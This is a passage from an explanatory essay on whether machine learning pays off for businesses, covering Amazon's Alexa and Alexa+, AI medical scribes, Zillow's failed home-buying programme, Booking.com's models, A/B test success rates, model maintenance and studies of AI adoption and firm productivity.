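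Echo owners may also spend more at Amazon for reasons unrelated to the speaker. Suppose households with an Echo spend $1,500 a year at Amazon and other households spend $1,200. If the first group was already spending $1,450 before it bought the speaker, the Echo accounts for at most $50 of that spending, or $2.50 of profit at a 5% margin. Amazon could have measured the effect by offering a large discount on the Echo to randomly chosen customers and comparing the later spending of everyone who received the offer with that of everyone who did not.

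Andy Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show how their products could become profitable without counting downstream impact. Amazon closed several products, including a video-calling device for which Jassy had set that condition.

Amazon disputes that Alexa failed. A spokeswoman told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used it to shop, but declined to give the amounts. She also said there was "no greater measure of success" than the hundreds of millions of Amazon devices in use, and that the opportunity was greater than a balance sheet would show. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon lists Alexa among the fields in which it has successfully invented.

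Amazon has a point about users. If each of 500 million devices were worth $1 a month more to its owner than the device cost, the consumer surplus would be $6 billion a year, more than the average annual loss. Part of that surplus would come from Amazon's shareholders, who paid for the low prices. Alexa could therefore have been a net benefit to society but a bad investment for Amazon.

### The Alexa+ relaunch

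Amazon rebuilt Alexa around generative AI so it can hold a conversation and carry out longer tasks, such as booking a restaurant. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung* that Amazon tied the new version, Alexa+, to Prime when it became clear that Alexa+ could not be profitable on its own. Alexa+ reached all US customers in February 2026. Prime members get it at no extra charge, and others can pay $19.99 a month.

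Alexa+ costs about $240 a year on its own, while Prime, which includes it, costs $139, so few people have a reason to buy it separately. Its income must come mainly from people who join or keep Prime because of the assistant. To earn $5 billion a year this way, Alexa+ would have to account for about 36 million Prime subscriptions at the US price, even if Prime's deliveries and films cost Amazon nothing. Amazon has not said how many subscribers Alexa+ has.

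In August 2026 Amazon also gave a basic version of Alexa+ to every compatible Fire TV device in the United States, with or without Prime. Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, reports that people talked to it nearly twice as much as to the old Alexa and chose its top result 40% more often, but notes that Amazon published no method or baseline for either figure.

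Use has grown. Amazon (2026) stated in October that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more. A year earlier, according to Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?*, customers were using Alexa+ four times as much as the original. The later figure may be lower because the two measures differ or because enthusiasts tried the new version first. More conversation requires more computing, and under a flat fee it brings in no extra money unless it affects subscriptions or sales.

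Shopping, the original hope, now looks more promising. *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping* (Wassel, 2026) reports that active users of Amazon's shopping assistant nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used it over 12 months, and quotes Jassy as saying that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not.

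That comparison is weak evidence that the assistant raises sales. Shoppers may be more likely to ask for advice about a $900 laptop than about toothpaste, in which case assisted orders would be larger even if the assistant had no effect. The figures also do not separate spoken requests from typed ones, so speech recognition may have contributed little to them. *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (2026), an October Reuters report carried by Dunya News, still described Alexa as having consistently lost money since its release.

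### Captions and call transcripts

The value of speech recognition is clearer where a company already pays people to transcribe speech. Suppose a broadcaster captions 5,000 hours of programmes a year at $1 a minute, which costs $300,000. If software writes the captions and an editor corrects them for 40 cents a minute, the broadcaster saves $180,000 a year, less the small cost of the software. Automatic captions on a home video save no money, because nobody would have paid for captions. They can be very valuable to a deaf viewer, but that value is consumer surplus, like most of the value of free translation.

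Call centres offer a similar saving. If agents spend a minute writing a summary after each of a million calls a year, the work takes about 16,700 hours and costs $333,000 at $20 an hour. Software that costs $50,000 a year and halves this time leaves the company about $117,000 a year better off, provided that the company schedules fewer hours or handles more calls. Managers can also search transcripts of every call, whereas previously they could listen to only a few.

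Amazon sells speech recognition to businesses as part of Connect, its service for contact centres. Technology Magazine reports that Connect's sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2025. That figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't measure what recognition alone is worth. It does show that businesses pay for a product that handles speech, which few households were willing to do.

### A randomised trial of medical notes

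Doctors spend much of their day writing notes. An AI scribe records and transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient, then uses a language model to draft the note, which the doctor corrects. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months.

| Scribe | Share of visits in which doctors used it | Change in note-writing time, compared with usual methods | 95% confidence interval |
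|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 29.5% | −9.5% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| Microsoft DAX Copilot | 33.5% | −1.7% | −9.4% to +5.9% |

Nabla's scribe saved doctors time, while the effect of Microsoft's was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the confidence intervals overlap, the trial is not good evidence that either product is better. Doctors using either scribe reported somewhat less exhaustion and said the scribes occasionally made clinically significant mistakes.

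HealthDay reports that writing time fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. If that difference applies to each note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day saves less than eight minutes. The average includes visits in which doctors left the scribe off, so the time saved per use was probably larger. But doctors may have chosen the visits where it would help most, so using it for every visit might not triple the benefit.

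Larger studies without random assignment point to somewhat bigger time savings. Mass General Brigham describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, and calls the reductions modest. TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* gives the reduction in documentation time as 16 minutes a day. Doctors' own estimates are less reliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most of the doctors surveyed reported saving hours a week.

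Human scribes are another possible baseline. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments in which scribes reduced documentation time by 36%. The settings differ too much to compare this directly with Nabla's 9.5%. But a scribe might cost $40,000 a year and software a few thousand, so the software could have the higher net value even if it saves much less time.

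### Who keeps the saving

Saving eight minutes a day helps a tired doctor, but a hospital that pays fixed salaries earns nothing from it unless the doctor sees more patients or bills more for each visit. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1,565 doctors at one Californian health system. After adjustment for earlier differences, doctors who adopted a scribe had 0.80 more visits a week than those who did not, and the increase in their billing was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. The hospital would gain $644 a year per doctor if the scribe cost $200 a month, but lose $556 if it cost $300.

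The doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so other changes in their work may explain part of the increase. The extra billing is also not necessarily all new value. If a more detailed note lets a hospital charge more for the same treatment, the hospital gains what the patient's insurer loses. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing, argues that the business case for these products increasingly depends on these higher charges, and that basic transcription is becoming a commodity now that one company offers a scribe free.

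Anyone can download eight of the leaderboard's ten most accurate models for transcribing short English clips, so a company can no longer charge much for accuracy alone. Call centres and hospitals pay for software that fits into their existing work and reduces a cost or increases their billing. Amazon had accurate recognition and a very large number of users, but the time an Echo saved benefited its owner, who had already paid for the speaker and owed Amazon nothing more.

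## Zillow's failed use of price predictions to buy homes

Since 2006, Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, has published the Zestimate, a free estimate of what a home would sell for. The estimates attract visitors, and Zillow charges estate agents for introductions to those visitors. In 2018 the company began to buy homes at prices guided by such predictions. It gave up buying homes in November 2021 after heavy losses.

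### From a free estimate to a cash offer

The median early Zestimate was as much as 14% away from the eventual sale price, according to BloombergQuint. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes, after an upgrade to a neural network. Listed homes are easier to estimate partly because the asking price is a strong hint, which a company doesn't have when it makes offers to owners before they list. On a $300,000 home, an error of 7.26% is about $21,800, and half of the estimates for unlisted homes have a larger percentage error.

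Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because a price ends up closer to an estimate when people use that estimate to set it. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market* (2023) compares similar homes and finds that owners asked 1.4% more when the Zestimate was too high than when it was too low. Buyers also paid 1.2% more, after adjustment for the asking price.

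Such errors do little harm on a website. An owner who sees an estimate of $320,000 for a $300,000 home loses nothing, and Zillow still gets the visit.

Zillow Offers was an iBuyer, or instant buyer, which paid owners cash for their homes, made repairs and resold them. Investors who later sued Zillow said that a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, then computer models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Their account is summarised in a court order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). In February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month by 2024.

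### The closure

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 18 October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was soon offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. That meant about 2,000 jobs based on the Inquirer's figure of roughly 8,000 employees, or 1,600 based on Michigan Public's figure of just over 6,400. Zillow also took a $304 million write-down on homes that it expected to sell for less than they had cost.

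| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 5,337 | 15,436 |
| Average selling price | $320,500 | $387,600 |
| Holding costs, such as utilities and taxes | $11.3 million | $62.3 million |
| Interest | $16.8 million | $63.8 million |
| Loss before tax | $320.3 million | $881.5 million |
| Loss per home sold | about $60,000 | about $57,100 |

Write-downs for all of 2021 came to $407.9 million, less than half of the home-buying segment's loss that year. Without them, the segment would still have lost about $474 million, or $31,000 per home sold. It had also lost heavily in 2020, though the pandemic had forced it to stop buying homes for several months while it kept paying its staff.

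Zillow also overestimated its losses on the homes it had bought. In November it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on them in the fourth quarter, but the annual total implies write-downs of only about $104 million after September.

### Why a model that is right on average can lose money

Suppose a company makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $300,000. Half of its offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low, so its average error is zero. The owners know what their homes are worth. The 50 who receive offers of $315,000 accept, and the 50 who receive offers of $285,000 sell to someone else. The company overpays by $15,000 for every home it buys, or $750,000 in total.

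Economists call this adverse selection. Published accuracy figures cover homes in general, but an iBuyer's profit depends only on the homes whose owners accept its offers. The average overpayment is smaller if some owners accept low offers because they need to move quickly. It falls from $15,000 to $9,000 when a fifth of the homes the company buys come from these owners.

If the company deducted $15,000 from every offer, the first group would be offered $300,000 and the second $270,000. If only the first group accepts, the company pays the right price but earns nothing to cover its costs. To make a profit, it needs enough owners who will take less than full value in return for a quick and certain sale.

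Owners also know about problems that are missing from the data, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour. A commentary in GeekWire argues that Zillow's model failed because of homeowners' decisions, not poor average accuracy. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*, by the economists Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), analysed the problem almost a year before the closure. According to Stanford GSB's account of the paper, an iBuyer must make offers quickly to attract sellers but still price each home accurately. Cars are easier to trade because they are more alike and dealers can move them to where the buyers are. In *iBuyers use data to buy houses and turn a profit* (Vanek Smith and Ma, 2021), Matvos said that iBuyers concentrated on places such as Phoenix and Atlanta, where many homes are standardised enough for an algorithm to price.

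On the earnings call the day of the announcement, Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers had accepted Zillow's offers (Zillow Group, 2021). In the worst case, these were the owners whose homes Zillow had overvalued the most. If its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4%, Zillow would then have overpaid by 7% on average. Many owners surely accepted for other reasons, so the true effect was probably smaller. Adverse selection also cannot explain the timing of the collapse, because Zillow already faced it in the second quarter of 2021, when it made money on the homes it sold.

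### Slower price growth, delays and debt

Zillow had to forecast prices three to six months ahead because it resold homes months after making its offers. If it expected a $300,000 home to gain 6% in that time and the home gained only 2%, the home would sell for $306,000 instead of $318,000, leaving Zillow $12,000 short of its forecast even though the price had risen.

A mistaken forecast for the whole market affects every home at once, so buying more homes does not reduce the average error. Errors about individual homes mostly cancel out in a large portfolio. If they were independent, with a standard deviation of 10%, they would typically change the average across 9,680 homes by only about 0.1%.

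Zillow aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on each home, before interest. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Allen Parker, its chief financial officer, said that the company's forecasts had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices early in the year, and that price growth had then slowed sharply. The slowdown affected other iBuyers too. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* states that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter.

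Renovation delays made home prices harder to predict and the homes more expensive to own. If interest, taxes and upkeep cost $1,500 a month, a three-month delay adds $4,500, or 1.5% of the price of a $300,000 home. That would use up most of Zillow's 2% margin for error. Its actual holding costs and interest rose from about $5,300 per home sold in 2020 to about $8,200 in 2021.

Debt magnified the risk. A company that borrows $255,000 to buy a $300,000 home puts in $45,000 of its own money, so a $15,000 loss costs it a third of its investment. If Zillow bought 5,000 homes a month, Barton's target, at the average price of 2021, a 6% loss on one quarter's purchases would come to about $350 million.

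### The model, the managers or the business

Barton blamed unpredictable prices for the closure, but he also told analysts that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. He thought the business would have to be 10 or 20 times larger to compete, and he was unwilling to risk the capital that growth would require.

The investors suing Zillow blame its managers. They allege that the model's offers were too low in the spring of 2021 because it underestimated how fast prices were rising, and that Zillow therefore missed its buying targets. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, managers then allegedly raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August. The investors say that Zillow also cut contractors' pay and that many contractors turned down work, which created the renovation backlog. According to a 2024 order in the same case, included in an appendix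 that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, offers rose by up to 7% and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

These are the investors' claims, and no court has yet decided whether they are true. Zillow argued on appeal that it did not reveal the "manual overlays" until 9 and 17 November 2021, which implies that it used them. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

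The alleged increases are about as large as the 5% to 7% loss Zillow expected on each home. If the claims are accurate, the managers' decision could account for most of the overpayment. But the managers would have had less reason to intervene if the model had kept up with the market in the spring. A useful test would compare the price the model alone would have offered for each home with Zillow's resale price.

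The overpayments account for less than half of the 2021 loss. Some of the rest came from closing the business, including $71.2 million of restructuring costs. Zillow would have lost most of the rest even with accurate forecasts, unless it had grown enough to spread its overheads over many more homes.

### Opendoor's record

Opendoor, a larger iBuyer founded in 2014, also bought homes with the help of price predictions, but it survived the 2021 slowdown. It bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, more than one and a half times as many as Zillow (RISMedia, 2021). *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) calculates that Opendoor's loss per home was shrinking as the company grew, while Zillow's was increasing even without the write-down. Zillow's own models or decisions must therefore explain part of its failure.

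Opendoor's later results are less encouraging. It lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose and the housing market weakened. The Real Deal's *Opendoor dismisses third quarter loss, looks ahead to new era* (2025) reports a net loss of $90 million for the third quarter of 2025, which the company's new management attributed to "the old Opendoor". Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) reports that 2.2% of that quarter's revenue was left after the direct costs of buying, repairing, holding and selling homes (the contribution margin).

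By the second quarter of 2026 the margin had risen to 5.8%, according to Opendoor (2026). The company sold 2,339 homes that quarter and earned about $21,800 on each before overheads, but its net loss was $162 million, or about $69,000 per home. If its other costs had stayed the same, it would have needed to sell more than four times as many homes to break even. Growing that much would require the kind of capital that Barton was unwilling to risk.

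Opendoor's management aimed to reach positive adjusted net income by the end of 2026, measured over the following 12 months, so the result will not be known until the end of 2027. Investors seem doubtful. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026) reports that the shares fell to $1.56 on 6 November.

Opendoor's record is therefore evidence that an iBuyer can price homes well enough to earn money on each sale, at least in some periods. It is also evidence that this may not be enough to make the business profitable, even after 12 years. The comparison with Zillow is limited because Opendoor had more experience and the two companies bought different homes.

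### The cost of one mistake

Fortune (2022) describes a home that Zillow bought for $350,000 and sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of $21,000 before closing and holding costs. To recover that loss, Zillow would have needed to make a 2% profit, the top of its target range, on three other homes bought at the same price. By contrast, a bad film suggestion usually wastes a few minutes of a Netflix member's time and costs Netflix nothing.

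Netflix can also see within minutes that someone has stopped watching, and it can run an A/B test before it adopts a new model. Zillow learned what a home would sell for only months after buying it, and by then it had bought thousands more. A small trial might not have revealed the risk, because Zillow made unusually large profits on the homes it sold in the spring of 2021, when prices were rising quickly.

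The case supports the argument on LessWrong that AI had succeeded mainly where mistakes do little harm. But prediction can still be useful where mistakes are expensive. Insurers and lenders also face adverse selection and large individual losses, and many stay profitable by charging enough to cover them. Zillow's losses also do not measure the incremental value of its model, because the natural baseline, a team of human valuers making offers on the same homes, might have lost even more.

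Zillow had to disclose this failure because it was a listed company and the losses were large, whereas many firms can quietly drop a model that does not work. Zillow kept the Zestimate, which still drew visitors to its website. Its segment that sells advertising and introductions to agents made $545 million before tax in 2021, the year Zillow stopped buying homes.

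## Success rates across many models and many firms

Google's search engine and Zillow's home-buying business are famous because of how they turned out, so they are poor evidence of how often machine learning pays. Calculating a success rate requires counting all attempts, including those nobody normally writes about. Some technology companies have published such counts for the changes they test, and economists have studied thousands of ordinary firms.

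### Booking.com's 150 models

By 2019 the travel site Booking.com was using about 150 machine-learning models. Some predicted whether a customer was planning a family trip, while others summarised reviews or set the font size on a page. Three of the company's employees, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, published a paper on what it had learned from the models. Colyer (2019) reports in *150 successful machine learning models* that every type of model had added value, and that machine-learning projects tended to return more than other successful projects.

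Booking.com measured these gains in randomised tests, so they are good evidence that machine learning repays its cost in some uses, though the company did not publish the costs. The paper covers only models that worked, so it doesn't give a success rate. Without one, the gains don't show whether machine learning returns more on average than other projects. Suppose a successful machine-learning project returns $3 million and a successful project of another kind returns $2.5 million, but half of the machine-learning projects fail and return nothing, compared with a quarter of the others. The average attempt would then return $1.5 million with machine learning and almost $1.9 million without it.

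Engineers usually check a new model offline, meaning on past data, before they show it to customers. The paper's best-known result is that improvements in offline accuracy had essentially no relationship with improvements in business measures such as conversion. Booking.com made 23 comparisons between a new model and one that had already proved its value, and Data Science Central's *Surprise* gives the correlation as −0.1. With so few comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.26, so the result is good evidence against a strong positive relationship but not against a weak one.

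Booking.com's researchers suggested several reasons. A model may already have captured nearly all the value available. It may also be good at the wrong task. One model, for example, learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. This attracted clicks but reduced bookings, apparently because people had too many similar hotels to compare. Some customers also seemed to find very accurate predictions unsettling.

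Another reason is that a better model often makes the same choice as the old one. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a Japanese presentation on the paper, gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. A new model corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so it is right 85% of the time. The two models disagree in only 15% of cases. If customers in those cases become 2% more likely to book, bookings rise by only about 0.3% overall.

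A more accurate model can be slower. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. If a model's better predictions raised conversion by 0.4% but it slowed the site by that much, it would lose the company money.

Amazon got a very different result. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in Amazon's search results. The best offline measures correctly predicted which model would lead to more items sold in 94% of pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in sales.

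The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues tried to predict only which model was better, whereas Booking.com's correlation also depended on how much better it was. Amazon's models also all did the same job, while Booking.com pooled models that did different jobs. The choice of offline measure mattered a great deal at Amazon. Measures based on actual purchases did best, while those based on estimated purchase probabilities correctly identified the better model in only 62% to 75% of all pairs.

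A delivery company's experience is closer to Amazon's. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports that offline gains from the company's earlier ranking models had consistently led to gains with customers. The company then ran three A/B tests of a model meant to encourage people to try new restaurants and shops. The first version raised the rate of first-time orders by 5.5% and overall conversion by 0.16%. The third raised first-time orders from shops by 1.31% but had no significant effect on overall conversion. Offline tests can therefore be a good guide to whether a model will improve the outcome it is trained for, but improving that outcome may add little to total sales.

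### How often tested changes succeed

The best-known success rate comes from Microsoft, which reported on its Bing blog in 2013 that fewer than a third of ideas improved the measure they were designed to improve, and that the rate was lower for its search engine. In a Microsoft presentation, Dmitriev (2016) reported that a third of the ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects rates from other companies.

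| Company | Share of changes that succeeded | Share of apparent successes that are probably false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column is calculated from the second. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work. With the usual standards, its tests detect 80 of those 100. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5%, or about 22, look like successes by chance. The company therefore counts about 102 successes, about a fifth of which are false.

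These rates are only a rough guide to machine learning, because they include changes to page design as well as to models, and the companies count success differently. They also cover products that engineers had already improved for years. A 10% success rate at Netflix means its current system is hard to beat, and that system may still be far better than a popularity list.

Airbnb's switch to deep learning followed a similar pattern. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar et al., 2018) describes the change as a long series of refinements. Colyer (2019), in *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search*, quotes the team as saying that "deep learning was steep learning for us". Airbnb's first neural network left bookings unchanged, and more attempts failed than succeeded, but later versions increased bookings.

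A low success rate can still be profitable, because a few ideas produce most of the gains. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,505 experiments at Bing and found that typical effects were tiny while a few were very large. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their estimate that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. A company that tries 50 ideas at $200,000 each still makes a $20 million profit if only one works and earns $30 million. At the same success rate, a company that can afford only five attempts has a 90% chance of finding nothing and losing its $1 million.

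One of Bing's most valuable ideas was a new way to display advertising headlines, which did not involve machine learning. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, recount that an employee suggested it in 2012 and managers gave it a low priority, although it needed only a few days of an engineer's time. When Bing eventually tested it, revenue rose by 12%.

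Published gains from individual tests are also likely to be too high. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* that the winners of thousands of tests are a mixture of good ideas and lucky ones. Adding up their measured effects therefore overstates what the company gained. Meta's announced advertising gains are probably too high for the same reason.

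### The cost of keeping a model working

An A/B test measures a model's benefit over a few weeks, but the company must maintain the model as long as it uses it. Suppose a model costs $500,000 to build and adds $600,000 a year. Without maintenance, it would pay for itself in ten months. If two engineers at $200,000 a year each maintain it, only $200,000 a year is left, and the payback takes two and a half years.

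*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, argued that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain, and that these maintenance costs are common and easy to miss. Technical debt is a programmer's term for shortcuts that save time now but create extra work later.

One cause is that a model combines all its inputs, so engineers cannot change one input without affecting how the model uses the others. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a delivery app predicts arrival times partly from restaurants' cooking times, and another team's database always records those times as five minutes too short. The model learns to add five minutes. When the other team fixes the database, every prediction becomes five minutes too long, although the data have improved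 and nobody changed the model.

A model can also influence the data it will learn from later. If a recommender never shows a film, it never collects evidence that people would enjoy it. Other teams may use a model's predictions without telling its owners, who can then break those teams' products by improving the model.

Sculley and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of the code in a mature machine-learning system may do the learning, while most of the rest moves data in and out of the learning program. They wrote from experience at one company and didn't estimate maintenance costs in money, so their paper helps explain why maintenance is expensive but is weaker evidence of how much it costs.

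Vela and colleagues (2022) measured one reason models are expensive to maintain in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*. They trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from several industries and tested them on progressively newer data. Accuracy declined in 91% of cases. A company can often fix this by retraining the model, but it has to notice the problem first. There is little public data on what large firms spend on maintenance.

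### Firms that invest in AI grow faster

Outside the technology sector, few companies publish experiments, so economists compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. These comparisons can mislead because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. If a retailer doubles its sales by opening shops in good locations and then hires ten data scientists, the growth will appear to come from the data scientists in a simple comparison.

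In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured each firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. They identified these employees from online résumés and used job advertisements to measure demand for such workers. The résumé database covers 535 million people, including about 64% of the US workforce in 2018, according to Swedroe's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Firm Growth, Product Innovation*.

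The main analysis followed US listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. When a company's AI share rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales grew by about 20% more over the eight years, or roughly 2% a year. Employment grew by almost as much, so sales per worker barely changed, and there was no clear improvement in productivity. Additional trademarks and product patents suggest that the companies grew mainly by creating new products. The growth was concentrated among firms that were already large.

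To separate cause from correlation, Babina and colleagues looked at which firms had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. When commercial interest in AI took off, those firms could hire AI specialists more easily than others, whatever their own prospects. An analysis based on this advantage gave similar results, which makes it less likely that growth was simply causing AI investment. But these universities probably supply other talented graduates too, who could also have contributed to the growth.

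Counting specialists also misses firms that buy finished software. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) addresses this by using records of which AI products companies have installed at each site.

A recent working paper by Morse and Nain (2026) studies companies whose own innovations draw on AI, using AI research from federal and university laboratories to help separate cause from correlation. These companies grew faster in output, employment and profit, and automation was not the main reason. They also needed more capital. If a company's profit rises from $10 million to $12 million while its capital rises from $100 million to $120 million, its return on capital stays at 10%.

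### The productivity J-curve

New technology can lower a firm's productivity before raising it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

Suppose a factory's workers produce $10 million of goods in 100,000 hours, or $100 an hour. The factory installs software that predicts when machines will break down. In the first year, the workers spend 6,000 of their 100,000 hours cleaning data and learning new procedures, so output falls to $9.4 million and measured productivity falls to $94 an hour. The cleaned data and training are valuable, but the accounts show only the drop in output. If breakdowns later become rarer and output reaches $10.5 million, productivity rises to $105 an hour.

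*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) examines AI adoption and productivity using US Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, productivity was about 1.3 percentage points lower at firms that adopted AI. Adjusting for the fact that firms expecting to benefit are more likely to adopt raised the estimated short-term loss to about 60 percentage points.

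A typical factory probably did not lose that much. Corrections of this kind often rely on a minority of firms whose decisions depended on some outside factor, and they can be imprecise, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets.

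Firms that adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later. Leaving out the firms that closed can make a loss look like a gain. If 100 factories of equal size adopt AI, and then 30 close while the other 70 grow by 10%, a study of the survivors would show growth even though the group's total output fell by 23%.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse. A firm may look less productive in the first year whether it is investing in a valuable change or wasting its money, so an early loss is not evidence of later gains. A manager who cites the J-curve should be able to explain what the firm is building and when the benefit should appear.

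In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To reduce the bias from successful firms buying more AI, they matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption to predict the European firm's. They estimated that AI raised output per worker in Europe by 4% on average, with no sign of job losses in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, as did firms that also invested in software, data and training.

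For a firm that produces $100,000 of output per worker each year, the estimated 4% gain is $4,000 per worker. That is before costs, so a firm that spends $5,000 a year per worker on software and training would still lose money. The method also assumes that American adoption affects a European firm's productivity only through that firm's own use of AI. This could be wrong if, for example, an industry with many AI users is also benefiting from other new technology.

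The European results may differ from McElheran and colleagues' because the data are more recent and cover services as well as manufacturing. Another possible reason is that a firm that starts using a chatbot to draft documents has much less to reorganise than a factory that changes how it controls its machines.

### How many firms use AI

AI adoption figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses about their use of AI. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share was roughly 18% by the end of 2025, and much of that increase came from the new wording.

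*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher rate of AI use. In its survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70% said their firms used AI. Most American businesses are very small, so a survey that counts every business equally will report less use than one that includes more large firms.

More than 80% of the firms in the executives' survey reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may fail to notice a gain of 1% or 2%, and their forecasts may be too hopeful, so neither answer is a measurement. But the survey is a reason not to treat adoption as evidence of value, especially since the firms counted as users include both those that pay for chatbot subscriptions and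 those that have rebuilt their warehouses around predictions.

### The claim that 95% of projects fail

In 2025 many newspapers reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no return. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at MIT. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. None of these was a random sample of firms or pilots.

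The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. The report estimates that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. Among those that ran a pilot, then, one in four succeeded, which is not far from Microsoft's success rate for tested changes. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use one, which is four out of five of those that ran a pilot.

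The researchers counted a specialised tool as a success if its users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This standard could exclude a tool that saved every employee ten minutes a day, because nobody would see the saving in the accounts, and it could include a tool that people merely believed was helping. The researchers looked for returns about six months after a pilot, which may be too early if the J-curve applies. They also had a stake in the result, since their project develops technology for AI agents and the report recommends systems of that kind.

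An older and equally popular statistic, that 85% of AI projects fail, has even less evidence to support it. It comes from a 2018 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 85% of projects through 2022 would "deliver erroneous outcomes".

This evidence doesn't show that most projects succeed. The controlled tests at Microsoft and Bing are much better evidence than either statistic, and most of the ideas in those tests failed too. But a test of one change to a search engine might take only a few days' work. A company that installs a new planning system may spend millions before it learns whether the system helps, so it needs a much higher success rate.

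### Firms with less data and fewer decisions

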